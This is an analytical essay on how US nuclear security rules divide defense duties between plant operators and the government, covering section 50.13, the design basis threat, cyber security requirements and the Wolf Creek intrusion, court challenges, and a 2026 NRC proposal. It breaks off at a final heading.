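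| Foreign state | An intelligence service sends an identical team. On the NRC's reading, the operator must be able to stop it. On a literal reading of section 50.13, the operator need take no measures specifically against it. | An air force bombs the reactor. The operator need not stop the bombers, and section 50.13 excuses it from designing the plant specifically to withstand them. |

The boundary between the two columns is secret, but the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, wrote in a letter to the NRC's chairman about the proposed rule that operators had to prepare for three attackers before September 2001 and for five from 2003. If the second figure is right, a dozen well-armed extremists would exceed the DBT even if no government had sent them.

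Operators also have some duties in the right-hand column. The NRC expects guards to respond to any attack, even though they will be less effective against a stronger one. Since 2002 it has also required operators to plan how to keep the reactor and the spent fuel cool after losing large areas of the plant to fire or explosion. These plans would help after an air raid as well as a hijacking.

The airliner example also shows how the two concepts differ in practice. An attack can exceed what guards must stop, and the NRC can still require the plant's design to protect against it. Hundreds of commenters on the proposed rule asked the NRC to require a shield of steel beams and cables around each plant to stop an aircraft. The NRC refused because it considered its existing measures to limit the damage sufficient. It did not argue that section 50.13 prevented it from requiring the shield.

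### A foreign state with modest means

A team sent by an intelligence service is the difficult case because the two readings of section 50.13 give opposite answers. The literal reading has considerable support, since the rule names sabotage, which usually takes modest resources. The AEC also gave responsibility for dealing with hostile acts to both the armed forces and the internal security agencies, which suggests that it had foreign saboteurs in mind and expected federal agents to catch them.

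The reasons for the excuse are nevertheless weak in this case. Stopping a small team is practical, since operators already pay guards to do it. Federal agents may catch the saboteurs beforehand, but if they don't, only the operator's armed guards will be at the fence. And because the guards cannot tell who sent the intruders, a duty that depended on who sent them could not guide the guards during the attack. It would matter only afterward, when lawyers argued about whether the operator had done enough.

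The words "specific purpose" in section 50.13 offer a way to reconcile the two rules. The operator needs fences, cameras and armed responders to protect against domestic attackers, so the specific purpose of these defenses is not protection against an enemy, even though they would also stop an enemy's team. On this reading, the operator must still meet every requirement of the DBT. The NRC did not make this argument in 1994 or 2007, but it fits the text better than the claim that "sabotage" refers to something only an army can do.

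The reconciliation works only if a private group could plausibly mount the same attack. Suppose the intelligence agencies discovered a method that only foreign governments were using, and the NRC added it to the DBT for that reason. A measure against that method would have the specific purpose of protecting against a foreign government, and the operator could plausibly claim the excuse. This is unlikely with rifles and explosives, which private groups can also obtain, but it could easily happen with computer attacks, because governments have the staff and patience to develop methods that criminals may take years to copy.

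### What operators must do about hackers

The DBT has explicitly included cyber attacks since 2007. The operator's duties are in section 73.54 of the eCFR, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. The NRC published the section in March 2009 and required every company then operating a nuclear plant to submit a cyber security plan by November 23 of that year.

An operator must protect the computers and networks that serve safety, security and emergency preparedness, including communications with the outside world. It must also protect any supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. The attacks it must guard against include those that would:

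- alter or expose data or software,
- block access to systems or data, or
- disrupt the operation of equipment.

The operator first identifies which digital equipment needs protection. It then installs security controls in several layers, so that it can still detect an intruder who gets past one of them. It trains its staff and contractors, and it evaluates changes to the protected equipment before making them. Because some attacks will succeed anyway, the plan must cover how the operator will limit the consequences, correct the weakness the hackers used and restore the affected systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves the plan and can inspect the detailed procedures. Operators must also report certain cyber events to the NRC under its *Cyber Security Event Notifications* (2015).

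These duties do not depend on who the hacker is. The operator must provide protection "up to and including the design basis threat" (DBT), so it owes the same defense against a foreign intelligence officer as against an extortionist if the attack falls within the DBT.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) restricts access to the detailed guidance on the DBT, according to its *Integrated Comment Responses Supporting Final Rule* (2008), so an outsider cannot tell how capable a hacker the DBT assumes. When the NRC updates the DBT, its staff consider tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, and federal intelligence and law enforcement agencies comment on the result. A hacking technique that a foreign government has already used against energy companies should therefore at least be a candidate for inclusion.

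It is also harder to argue that a private company can't practically defend against hackers. In 2007 the NRC said it limited the DBT partly because private guards can't legally use the most powerful weapons, which are reserved for the military and the police. An operator doesn't need those weapons to disconnect a safety system from the internet or check a software update before installing it. One commenter on the 2009 rule told the NRC that electric utilities, chemical plants and refineries had already shown that a cyber security program for industrial control systems was feasible. But a government that keeps trying for years can still defeat such a program.

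### The intrusion at Wolf Creek

In March 2022 the United States publicly accused Russian intelligence officers of breaking into the network of an American nuclear operator. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarizes two indictments. One, which a federal grand jury in Kansas returned in August 2021, charges three officers of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, over a campaign against energy companies from 2012 to 2017.

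According to the indictment, the officers and their accomplices began by breaking into companies that supplied software for industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and turbines. They hid malicious code inside legitimate software updates, which customers then installed. The campaign put malware on more than 17,000 devices in the United States and abroad.

In 2014 the hackers began targeting particular companies and engineers. They sent deceptive emails to more than 3,300 people at over 500 companies and other entities, and also targeted government agencies, including the NRC. They planted code on websites that energy engineers often visited, to capture the engineers' login details. They used the emails to get into the business network of the Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation, which runs a nuclear plant near Burlington, Kansas.

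The business network was not directly connected to the plant's control equipment. Claims Journal (2022) quotes a statement in which Britain's Foreign Office accused the hackers of targeting the systems that control the plant, but added that they "failed to have any negative impact". The two accounts are compatible if the hackers wanted to reach the controls but got only as far as the business network. These remain allegations, and when the Justice Department published them, no one had arrested any of the accused.

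The breach doesn't by itself mean that Wolf Creek failed in its duty under section 73.54. An office computer falls outside that section if hackers could not use it to harm the plant's safety, security or emergency functions. But the incident provides little evidence of how the protected systems would have withstood a determined attack. The indictment alleges that the hackers typically used their first foothold in a network to reach other computers, so a plant's security depends heavily on how well the operator separates its office network from its other systems.

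The second indictment, which describes a more dangerous attack, charges Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defense ministry, over the 2017 hacking of a foreign refinery. Gladkikh and accomplices allegedly installed malware on the system meant to shut the refinery down safely in an emergency. They had designed the malware to make the refinery run unsafely while appearing normal, but it caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. They later tried and failed to hack a U.S. company that ran similar refineries.

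The refinery case is the better test of section 50.13. The alleged attackers worked for a foreign government and were trying to gain the ability to cause physical damage. They needed skill and time, but no aircraft or missiles. As the NRC interpreted the section in 1994 and 2007, it would excuse a reactor operator from protecting a safety system against a similar attack only if such an attack typically required a foreign military. The institute's link to the defense ministry does not settle that, because the answer depends on who else could have carried out the same attack.

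American officials urged companies to help defend themselves against Russian hackers. Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, stressed in the announcement the "urgent ongoing need for American businesses to harden their defenses". A federal advisory from the same time, which the National Law Review quotes, warned that state-sponsored Russian operations "continue to pose a threat to U.S. Energy Sector networks" and urged companies to adopt its recommendations. In 1967 the AEC had described hostile acts as a matter for the armed forces and the security agencies, but by 2022 the security agencies were publicly asking companies to do much of the defensive work, although such advice creates no legal duty.

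### Has the excuse ever covered a hacker?

No published decision by the NRC or a court seems to have applied section 50.13 to hackers, whether or not they worked for a government. In the best-documented challenge to the cyber rule, a petitioner asked the NRC to narrow section 73.54, arguing that it covered many computers with no direct connection to radiological sabotage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2021) denied the petition. According to its summary, the petitioner objected to the range of systems operators must protect, but not to defending them against governments. The NRC's pending proposal of June 2026 would also revise the cyber security requirements, but in its summary the agency promises continued protection against "credible threats" without distinguishing them by sponsor.

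A company that already runs a plant could not easily rely on the excuse in section 50.13, because that section excuses an applicant, while section 73.54 binds a licensee. The operator of a reactor licensed under Part 53 would not have this problem, because that part's version of the excuse names licensees first. Against that operator, the NRC would have to rely more heavily on its view that the excuse is about military attacks.

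The operator would also have to show that the hackers' government was an enemy. The United States was not at war with Russia when the hackers got into Wolf Creek's network. The rule can't require a war to have been declared already, because the AEC adopted it with Cuba in mind. But a Cuban air raid on Florida would itself have been an act of war, and it is much less clear that stealing an office worker's password makes a government an enemy. Insurers and their customers argue over a similar question when a policy excludes damage caused by war.

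Even a clear definition of an enemy would be of little use during an attack. Federal agencies had publicly linked the campaign that reached Wolf Creek to Russia before prosecutors named the suspects in 2022. But a company's staff have to act as soon as they find an intruder in the network, usually before anyone can tell them who it is.

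## How much can a private guard force be expected to stop?

A guard at the fence, like a technician who finds an intruder in the network, has to respond to whoever is there. But the operator doesn't have to prepare its guards for every possible attack. In 2007, the NRC revised the design basis threat (DBT) and limited it to the largest attack that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Critics objected that this standard had no clear meaning and was a disguised way of saving the industry money, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2009.

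The number of attackers is secret, so outsiders cannot judge directly whether it is too low. Indirect evidence comes from how the NRC chose the attackers, the stronger threat the government prepares for at its own nuclear sites, and the results of mock attacks. The question became more pressing in June 2026, when the NRC proposed letting some plants meet the standard without armed guards of their own.

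### How the NRC chose the attackers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission described part of its method in the 2007 rule. Its staff analyzed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including the few very large ones, and compared the results with earlier studies to look for long-term changes. They also examined terrorist manuals on armed assault and the few known attacks on guarded facilities. Federal law enforcement, intelligence and homeland security agencies took part.

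Even counting attackers requires judgment. Nineteen men carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001, and several commenters wanted plants to prepare for a similar number. The NRC replied that the government's annual terrorism report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings, which would mean four or five attackers in each. The FBI had counted the hijackings as a single act by four teams. The NRC said its analysis considered both views, but it did not say which it preferred.

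The NRC also considered the legal limits on guards' weapons. Guards generally have access only to weapons that civilians can own, although a 2005 law allowed the NRC to authorize some heavier ones. The NRC concluded that it would be unreasonable to require operators to defeat an attack that only military or police weapons could stop.

The limits of a private guard force are a good reason to exclude certain kinds of attack, such as an air raid, from an operator's responsibility, but a much weaker reason to limit the number of attackers on foot it must be ready for. If guards with rifles can stop five intruders, the operator can legally hire more guards to stop ten.

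The NRC assumed that operators share the defense of their plants with the police, the military and other federal agencies. When commenters wanted a clear limit to the operator's part, the NRC answered that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable" and that operators and agencies should plan their responses together. It expected guards to keep fighting a stronger force as well as they could, but the operator does not have to plan for such an attack or show how its guards would fare.

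The NRC declined to give criteria for using these considerations to set the number of attackers. It argued that detailed criteria would restrict its judgment, which rested on thirty years of regulating nuclear security. An outsider can therefore list what the commissioners considered, but cannot determine from the list how many attackers they should have chosen or whether they made a mistake.

### The classified details

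The NRC describes the attackers in detail in classified "adversary characteristics documents". It treats these documents as guidance and says they are not legally enforceable, so it can revise them without asking for public comment, as long as the new details fit the general wording of the public rule.

Citizen groups objected that the NRC was making rules in secret. Industry groups also objected, because they wanted the documents to be part of the rule so that operators would have a say before the NRC changed them. The NRC refused, partly because incorporating the documents might expose them to disclosure.

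While the public was still commenting on the rule, the NRC showed drafts to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main association, so that it could help operators plan their defenses. It also showed them to New Jersey and Illinois, which had obtained clearance. The NRC maintained that it had received no private comments on the rule as a result.

Some secrecy is necessary, since an attacker who knew the number could bring more people. But the NRC's decision to brief two states shows that it can let independent reviewers examine the details without publishing them. Cleared reviewers with no stake in the cost of guards could have told the public whether the chosen attack seemed reasonable without revealing its size.

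### Why cost may not count

A court had already restricted the reasons the NRC could use to limit the design basis threat. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Atomic Energy Act forbids the NRC to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate, but allows it to do so when considering improvements beyond that level.

If a plant needs twenty more guards to reach adequate protection, for example, the NRC must require them even if the owner says it can't afford them. The court added that adequate protection does not mean absolute protection, so the NRC can accept some risk. In a case two years later, the same court allowed the NRC to decide case by case what is adequate, without a formula.

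The NRC said that it had not considered cost in choosing the attackers for the 2007 rule, because the rule set the level of adequate protection. It added that cost might affect how operators carry out the rule, "as described in" the adversary characteristics documents and other guidance. It meant the relative cost of different ways to meet a requirement, which is legitimate to compare. But those documents also contain the details of the attack, and the public cannot check that cost influenced only how operators meet the requirements.

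### The challenge in court

Two citizen groups, Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, challenged the rule before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. New York challenged it separately, and California supported them. The two groups had also sued in 2003, when the NRC strengthened the DBT through secret orders without public comment. That case stopped when the NRC agreed to write a public rule.

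The groups' lawyers argued in *Brief for Petitioners* (Nelson and Rosenbaum, 2007) that the NRC had not explained how it decided what guards could reasonably be expected to stop, and they suspected the decision was based on cost. In their *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (Nelson and Rosenbaum, 2008), they wrote that the NRC had given no coherent reason why preparing for more attackers would be unreasonable, other than the expense of a larger guard force. Limits on weapons could not be the reason, they argued, because a ban on anti-aircraft missiles does not stop a company from hiring more people.

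Nelson and Rosenbaum also disputed the link between the standard and adequate protection. The NRC had reasoned that a plant was adequately protected if it could stop the largest attack its guards could be expected to handle. But guards can be as good as can reasonably be expected and still lose to an attack that is quite likely to happen. In court, the NRC's lawyers conceded that the two ideas were "independent" and argued that the government's forces would handle anything the guards could not. Nelson and Rosenbaum replied that the commissioners had never found that larger attacks were unlikely, or that soldiers or police would arrive in time to stop one.

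The court ruled for the NRC on July 24, 2009. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall and Thomas, 2009), Judge Cynthia Hall wrote for the majority that the standard was not new, because the NRC had always considered whether a threat was credible and whether private guards could practically deal with it, even though it had never said so in one place. The majority deferred to the NRC's reading of its own rules, which it would reject only if it was plainly wrong. The Supreme Court narrowed this kind of deference in 2019, so a court might examine the NRC's explanation more closely today.

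On cost, the majority held that the standard reflected practicality, feasibility and a proper division of work between companies and government. It suggested that an operator might find it hard to maintain facilities for a private "standing army". This is unconvincing, because an operator with enough money can build barracks and firing ranges, and the challengers were asking for a larger guard force, not an army.

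There are better reasons to limit the size of a guard force. Operators may struggle to recruit enough people who will fight well against attackers prepared to die. Each additional guard is also one more armed person inside the plant who might be working for the attackers. Both problems would remain even with unlimited money. But neither the NRC nor the majority said how serious they were, or at what number of guards they would become decisive.

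### An airliner compared with a missile

Most of the case concerned aircraft. The NRC had left air attack out of the DBT and refused to require steel shields around plants. It reasoned that stopping an aircraft requires military weapons, that a company would struggle to identify a hostile plane and get permission to fire in time, and that a missed shot could hit the surrounding community.

The majority agreed that an airliner differs from a truck or a team of gunmen. Guards can fight attackers who use a truck to get into a plant or close to it, but an airliner is itself the weapon, and its impact leaves no survivors for them to fight. Hall compared it to a missile, which only anti-aircraft weapons could stop. She therefore concluded that the rationale of the enemy-of-the-state rule also applied to terrorists in aircraft.

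This went further than the NRC, which had insisted in 2007 that an attack beyond the DBT and an attack by an enemy of the state were different things. The majority did not say that hijackers are enemies under section 50.13, but it used the reason for that section to excuse operators from defending against them. On this view, whether an operator is excused depends on the weapons it would need to defend itself, so an attack by a private group with a sufficiently powerful weapon could excuse the operator just as an attack by a foreign air force would.

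The comparison with a missile explains why guards should not have to shoot down an airliner, but not why the owner should not have to build a steel barrier against one. The majority answered that the NRC first decides whether guards can actively fight a threat, and considers barriers only if they can. Once the agency had excluded aircraft from the DBT, it did not have to consider a shield as part of that rule. But this order makes the result depend on what guards can do, even when the proposed defense would not need them.

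The challengers pointed out that the NRC had required barriers against truck bombs in 1994. The majority replied that the agency had described those barriers as a prudent extra, not as necessary for adequate protection. The majority added that there are far fewer aircraft than trucks, and that federal agencies monitor air traffic more closely than anyone can monitor road traffic. These are sensible reasons for treating the two threats differently, but they mainly suggest that an air attack is less likely, not that a plant would survive one.

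The NRC still had to show that plants were adequately protected against aircraft by other means. The majority accepted that federal agencies would probably prevent most attacks and that operators' emergency measures would limit the damage from any that succeeded. It followed another appeals court's decision in *Riverkeeper v. Collins* (2004), which held that relying on other agencies does not amount to ignoring a risk. It also noted that the NRC had never claimed to lack the power to add air attacks to the design basis threat, so the agency could still add them.

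### The footnote on *Siegel*

The NRC won, but a footnote in the majority opinion limits its discretion. In 1968, the court in *Siegel* had let the AEC ignore enemy attack and sabotage entirely when deciding whether a plant was safe enough. Hall wrote that such broad discretion "would not apply today". The NRC had since made the DBT part of adequate protection, and in 2005 Congress had ordered it to revise the DBT and consider a list of specific threats.

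The footnote has limited force as precedent because the court did not need it to reach its decision. It also does not overturn section 50.13, which nobody in the case had challenged. But its reasoning is sound, because an agency that has spent thirty years defining the saboteurs a plant must be able to defeat can't easily argue that sabotage is irrelevant to safety. If the NRC tried to abolish the DBT and rely on *Siegel*, it would have to explain why Congress's instructions no longer mattered.

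### Judge Thomas's dissent

Judge Sidney Thomas agreed with the majority that the reasonable-expectation standard was a lawful way to divide responsibility between companies and the government. He disagreed only about aircraft. The NRC had claimed that engineering studies of a few plants confirmed a low likelihood that an airliner would both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. Thomas found that every study the court could actually read pointed the other way:

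- A 1974 article concluded that even a small plane could damage a reactor core.
- A 1982 study of the Indian Point plant in New York warned that a light aircraft hitting the control building could lead to a meltdown.
- Argonne National Laboratory, a government research center, warned in 1982 of "serious damage if not total meltdown" if a crash caused part of the cooling system to lose pressure quickly.
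- The NRC itself found in 2001 that a crash had a substantial chance of causing catastrophic damage to a pool of spent fuel.
- A German reactor safety organization found in 2002 that a crash could destroy much of a reactor building and cause a radioactive leak.

The NRC had not rebutted or even mentioned these studies, and it had not shown the judges its own, even with the sensitive parts removed. In Thomas's view, the failure to discuss contrary evidence was enough to make the decision unlawful.

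The older studies do not prove that the NRC was wrong. The majority noted that the worst outcome would require several failures at once, many of which depend on the plant's design. By 2002, when the NRC ordered operators to prepare for large fires and explosions, three of the five studies were at least twenty years old. The agency may have had good answers, but it didn't give them, which is what Thomas objected to.

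Thomas also found the NRC's position inconsistent. In 1994 the NRC had judged that truck bombs could contribute substantially to the risk of core damage, and it required barriers against them. It now considered barriers against aircraft unnecessary, without explaining why an airliner full of fuel was less dangerous than a truck full of explosives. The majority had dealt with this by classifying the truck barriers as an extra. That answers the legal question of what the NRC had to require, but not Thomas's factual question of whether an airliner would do less damage.

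### Did the industry influence the limit?

The lawsuit could not settle whether cost had affected the choice of attackers, because the judges saw only the NRC's public explanation. Congress's auditor, the GAO, had better access for its March 2006 review of how the NRC had arrived at the stronger DBT of 2003.

The GAO found the process generally logical. Trained staff had studied what terrorists had shown they could do, and the final number of attackers was close to what the staff first recommended. The final list of weapons was not close to their first recommendation. The staff had dropped or changed some of their proposals after the industry objected, though NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the staff still wanted. The GAO concluded that the process created the appearance that the NRC had been guided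 by what the industry considered reasonable and feasible rather than by the threat.

That appearance is not proof, and the review mostly supports the NRC on the most important point, the number of attackers. But the standard is vague, and without written criteria for what makes a weapon unreasonable to defend against, nobody can tell whether the commissioners removed one for a good reason or because the defense was expensive. The GAO recommended that the NRC develop explicit criteria, but in the final rule a year later, the NRC said it preferred to keep its flexibility.

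### Stronger defenses at government sites

The U.S. government also guards nuclear weapons and the material for making them, mostly at sites belonging to the Department of Energy and the military. In their 2013 study, *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, Lara Kirkham and Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas at Austin found that the government prepared for stronger attacks at these sites than the NRC required commercial power plants to withstand. They recommended a common standard for every site where an attack could be catastrophic.

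The usual defense of the difference is that a stolen nuclear weapon could kill far more people than a damaged reactor. That may justify spending more on weapons sites, but the reasonable-expectation standard is supposed to reflect what private guards can do, not the consequences of an attack. Many guards at Energy Department sites also work for private contractors, and they can carry heavier weapons because federal law allows it. A private employer therefore doesn't by itself make a guard force weak. Its limits depend largely on what Congress and the regulator permit and require.

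The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may expect more of some private guards than of others. Some commercial fuel facilities process uranium or plutonium that could be used in a bomb, and they employ private guards, as power plants do. The NRC's public rules describe the same kinds of attackers for both, but the agency acknowledged in 2007 that its classified guidance for the two differs. If that guidance assumes stronger attackers at the fuel facilities, the NRC's standard for guards depends partly on how much harm an attack could do. Only people with clearance can check whether it does assume this.

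### What mock attacks can measure

The mock attacks at power plants show whether guards can defeat the DBT. The guards mostly seem able to, since the attackers succeeded in only one of the NRC's exercises in 2012.

But the exercises don't show that the NRC is asking for as much as it reasonably could, because the mock attackers have only the strength that the DBT gives them. Repeated wins against them could mean that the guards are excellent or that the attackers are too weak. To find the largest attack that a private force can stop, the NRC would have to add attackers until the guards began to lose.

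### The proposal of June 2026

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) published its proposed security rule on June 26, accepted comments until July 27, and had not finalized it by late October.

The NRC estimates that the savings over thirty years would be $561 million to $1.01 billion, depending on the discount rate. Almost all of this would go to the industry. The savings come to between $45 million and $52 million a year, or less than $800,000 for each of the 65 plant sites in the 2014 congressional count. That figure includes savings on drug testing and spent fuel storage.

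That sum would pay for only a small part of a force of 75, so the NRC does not seem to expect most owners to dismiss their guards. But the figure is a forecast of owners' choices and doesn't limit what the rule would let them do.

Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the proposal's "clear objective" is to save reactor owners money on security. He objects that it would let owners rely solely on local police and would tolerate radiation releases larger than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979.

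The proposed text supports the first criticism, but it sets conditions. An owner that wanted to rely entirely on the police or other outside responders would first need the commissioners' approval. It would have to build barriers that hold attackers back until help arrives, and plan for times when the police are unavailable. It would also have to show that the combined response could defeat the DBT, and include the police in its tests of that response. An owner that kept some of its own armed responders and relied on the police for the rest would not need advance approval, but would have to justify the arrangement in its security plan.

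Lyman doubts that the police are adequate substitutes, because they have other duties and may lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. The conditions only partly address this concern. The NRC's training and qualification requirements for armed responders would not apply to police officers, and the owner would only have to make periodic training available to them. The owner also cannot order a police department to keep officers free for the plant. The option seems best suited to new types of reactor that would take attackers a long time to damage, and the NRC expects that such alternatives would mostly suit reactors not cooled by ordinary water.

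The NRC limits the DBT partly because the law restricts guards' weapons. Relying on the police would also weaken that reason, since those restrictions don't apply to police officers in the same way. The NRC could then reasonably ask whether the plant should prepare for a stronger attack, a possibility the proposal does not address.

The criticism about radiation is also largely correct. Security programs must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The proposal would instead require them to prevent a release that exceeds dose limits taken from the licensing rules. For reactors under Part 50, those rules use a radiation dose of 25 rem to a person at the plant's boundary over any two-hour period. The NRC estimates that a person at the boundary of Three Mile Island would have received less than 0.1 rem over the whole accident. An attack could therefore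 cause a much larger release than that accident and stay within the limit.

The change would also alter what counts as a failure. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the containment held in most of the radioactivity. If saboteurs caused the same damage today, the plant's security program would have failed in its main task, though it would have passed the proposed test.

The NRC's reason for the change is that some new reactors have no conventional core to damage. It says existing plants would comply by continuing to prevent core damage, which is true, but their owners could also choose the new test. The licensing rules describe 25 rem as a reference value for judging a design, not as an acceptable dose for the public in an emergency. So Lyman goes too far in saying that the NRC considers such disasters "acceptable", but a security program would no longer have to prevent all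 of them.

Lyman does praise one part of the proposal, which would strengthen protection against theft of certain more highly enriched fuels that many experimental reactors need. Other parts would have guards practice less. Plants would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year, though each plant would still run at least one a year. Together with the commissioners' decision in April to hand the NRC's own exercises to operators, this would leave less independent evidence of how well guards perform.

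The proposal does not change section 50.13 or the substance of the DBT, but part of its explanation is relevant to both. The NRC wants to relax the rules for handling sensitive security information, which operators must now keep on computers with no connection to other networks. It argues, among other reasons, that the current rules do not fit the DBT's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors".

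In 2007 the NRC said that the DBT does not focus on who the attackers are or who sponsors them. The new remark is not part of the proposed rule and would not bind anyone, but an operator could cite it to argue that it was never responsible for preparing for a foreign government's agents. The remark is also a strange reason to relax these protections, because a foreign intelligence service is among those most likely to steal a plant's security plans.

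## Who defends a plant against what its operator need not stop?

An American nuclear operator does not have to stop an air raid, or a ground assault larger than the design basis threat (DBT). That job falls to the police, federal agencies and the armed forces, which do a good deal to prevent such attacks. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no authority over these bodies, and nobody has to show in advance that they could defend a particular plant.

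In 2009 the NRC also began requiring designers of new reactors to plan for an airliner that nobody stops from hitting the plant. Drones now pose a problem for both approaches, because almost anyone can fly one over a reactor and the plant's guards are not allowed to shoot it down.

### When the guards are outmatched

In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to fix the point where the operator's duty ends. It expects guards who face attackers beyond the design basis threat (DBT) to keep fighting with "a graded reduction in effectiveness". A guard force that can reliably stop five attackers might still stop eight, and would at least delay twelve while help was on its way.

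There is good reason not to draw a sharp line between the operator's responsibility and the government's. Guards might hold back if they thought a fight had become someone else's job, and nobody can count the attackers accurately in the first few minutes. But the NRC approves and tests the operator's plan for attacks within the DBT, while for larger attacks it said only that it expected operators and the authorities to use "whatever resources are necessary". It added that it cannot demand the deployment of military forces, and that Congress had not chosen to require it.

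*The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) describes a letter that Paul Leventhal and Dan Hirsch, who each ran a small nuclear watchdog group, sent to the NRC's chairman soon after September 11, 2001. They wanted him to ask the Pentagon for anti-aircraft weapons at nuclear plants and to request National Guard troops to reinforce the plants' guards. The chairman replied that the agency was evaluating its requirements and legal authority, which Lyman considers a non-answer.

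### The case for federal guards

Several people who commented on the 2007 rule argued that the government must defend plants against any threat that operators are excused from stopping. If the NRC thought it unreasonable to expect private guards to stop an air attack, they wrote, it had to ask the Department of Homeland Security or the military to take full responsibility for protecting the plants.

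The first half of this argument is sound. The government excuses the operator because someone else is better placed to do the job, and that reason disappears if nobody else does it. But the government could take responsibility for air attacks without replacing the plant's guards, because armed federal officers on the ground couldn't stop an airliner either.

The NRC's *Security Agency Study*, a 1976 report to Congress, had concluded that federal guards would be no more effective than properly trained private guards. In 2007 the NRC's main objection was that federal guards would split the command of the plant. The people who run the reactor and the people who guard it now work for the same operator. Suppose that during an attack the control room needs a technician to open a valve in a building where the guards are fighting. The operator can now weigh the danger to the technician against the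 danger to the reactor itself, but if the guards worked for the federal government, the plant's managers would have to negotiate the decision with them.

The NRC also objected to the cost. It estimated that the government would have to hire more than 7,000 people, over twice the NRC's staff at the time, and spend perhaps more than $1 billion a year. Under some past bills, the NRC would have run the force, making it both the regulator and a provider of security.

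The cost estimate overstates the net cost because it counts only what the government would spend. Owners would no longer have to pay for their own guards, so much of the billion dollars would be a cost shifted from electricity customers to taxpayers. The objection about command is stronger, but it applies to any outside help. If an attack exceeds the DBT, police officers or soldiers will have to join the fight, and the plant will have a divided command during the attack.

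The NRC's argument also leaves out weapons. A federal force might be allowed to carry some weapons that private guards legally can't, and could then defend against a larger attack. The 1976 finding that federal guards would perform no better than private ones doesn't address that possibility.

The NRC preferred to station police or National Guard troops outside a plant when the danger seemed high, as some states had done. This keeps the operator in charge inside the fence and lets the authorities add people quickly, but it works best with warning of an attack. Some other countries keep state forces at their plants permanently.

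### What federal and local agencies do

Most of the government's protection against air attack takes place far from the plants. After 2001 the government put more air marshals on flights, tightened the screening of passengers and cargo, and had airlines reinforce cockpit doors. The NRC favored this approach because stopping a hijacker at the airport protects every possible target. The military can also send fighters to patrol over a plant.

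The airspace over power plants is mostly open. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "strongly" advises pilots to avoid flying over the plants and warns them not to loiter nearby, but in 2007 the NRC rejected requests for no-fly zones. A no-fly zone would make a suspicious aircraft easier to identify but would not physically stop it.

Even the appearance of protection can help. According to the 9/11 Commission, as Lyman relates, al-Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because the plotters thought the airspace around it was protected. Lyman adds that they were wrong. Their mistake may have spared the plant, but attackers' ignorance is not a reliable defense.

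Operators make plans with the local police in advance. In 2005 the NRC told operators how to improve their emergency plans, including by notifying the agency within 15 minutes of a security emergency so that federal help could start moving. From 2005 to 2007 the Department of Homeland Security led a "comprehensive review" of each of 65 plant sites. Reviewers examined how attackers might strike, what damage they could do, and how the owner, the police and the emergency services would respond together. Edwin Lyman reported in Nuclear Engineering International in 2010 that the reviews had identified about 1,800 possible improvements. The department said that some had made plants more secure, but Lyman found little public information about which had been carried out.

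In March 2006 the NRC held an exercise on an aircraft attack with Homeland Security, the FBI and Northern Command, the military command responsible for defending the United States. It was a "tabletop" exercise, in which officials talk through an imaginary attack. The NRC reported that the exercise reconfirmed each agency's responsibilities and clarified how the agencies would communicate. This helps because confusion over who should call whom can waste the few minutes available. But a tabletop exercise can't test whether a fighter would reach the plant before the airliner did.

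### *Riverkeeper v. Collins*

In November 2001 Riverkeeper, a group that protects the Hudson River, asked the NRC to impose new conditions on Indian Point, a nuclear plant with about twenty million people living within fifty miles. The group wanted a permanent no-fly zone within ten nautical miles of the plant and a system to defend that zone. It also wanted the owner to move spent fuel from its cooling pools to dry containers inside a bunker.

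The NRC refused most of this a year later. It said that the best protection against air attack was security at airports and on aircraft, and that it could not expect operators to "acquire and operate antiaircraft weaponry". It also disclosed that the FAA and the Defense Department had acted more than once to protect the airspace over particular plants from threats that seemed credible at the time but all turned out to be false alarms. The agencies were evidently willing to respond to a warning, though a sudden hijacking would give them much less time.

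Riverkeeper appealed, but the Second Circuit dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in *Riverkeeper, Inc. v. Collins* (2004). Under a Supreme Court precedent, courts generally can't review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action, since the agency is better placed to decide how to use its staff and money. Riverkeeper relied on a possible exception for an agency whose policy is so extreme that it amounts to an "abdication" of its legal duty.

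Judge Sack found that the NRC had not abdicated its responsibilities. It had tightened security in other ways and had concluded, "right or wrong", that other agencies were dealing with the threat from the air. He wrote that relying on them was "not equivalent to ignoring the risk", but suggested that the answer might be different if the NRC had indisputable proof that plants were not adequately secure and still did nothing.

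This reasoning makes sense as an answer to the charge of abdication, because an agency that has considered a danger and left it to others has not abandoned its duty, even if it has misjudged them. But the court decided little more than that, as the words "right or wrong" show. It did not examine whether the FAA or the military could protect Indian Point, and it called Riverkeeper's concerns "plainly serious".

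In 2009 the Ninth Circuit relied on *Riverkeeper* when it upheld the NRC's decision to leave air attack out of the DBT. The Ninth Circuit did have the power to review that decision, and it had to consider whether plants were adequately protected, which depends heavily on whether the other agencies can do what the NRC expects of them. A statement that the NRC had not ignored the risk was weak evidence that anyone had dealt with it.

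### If nobody checks

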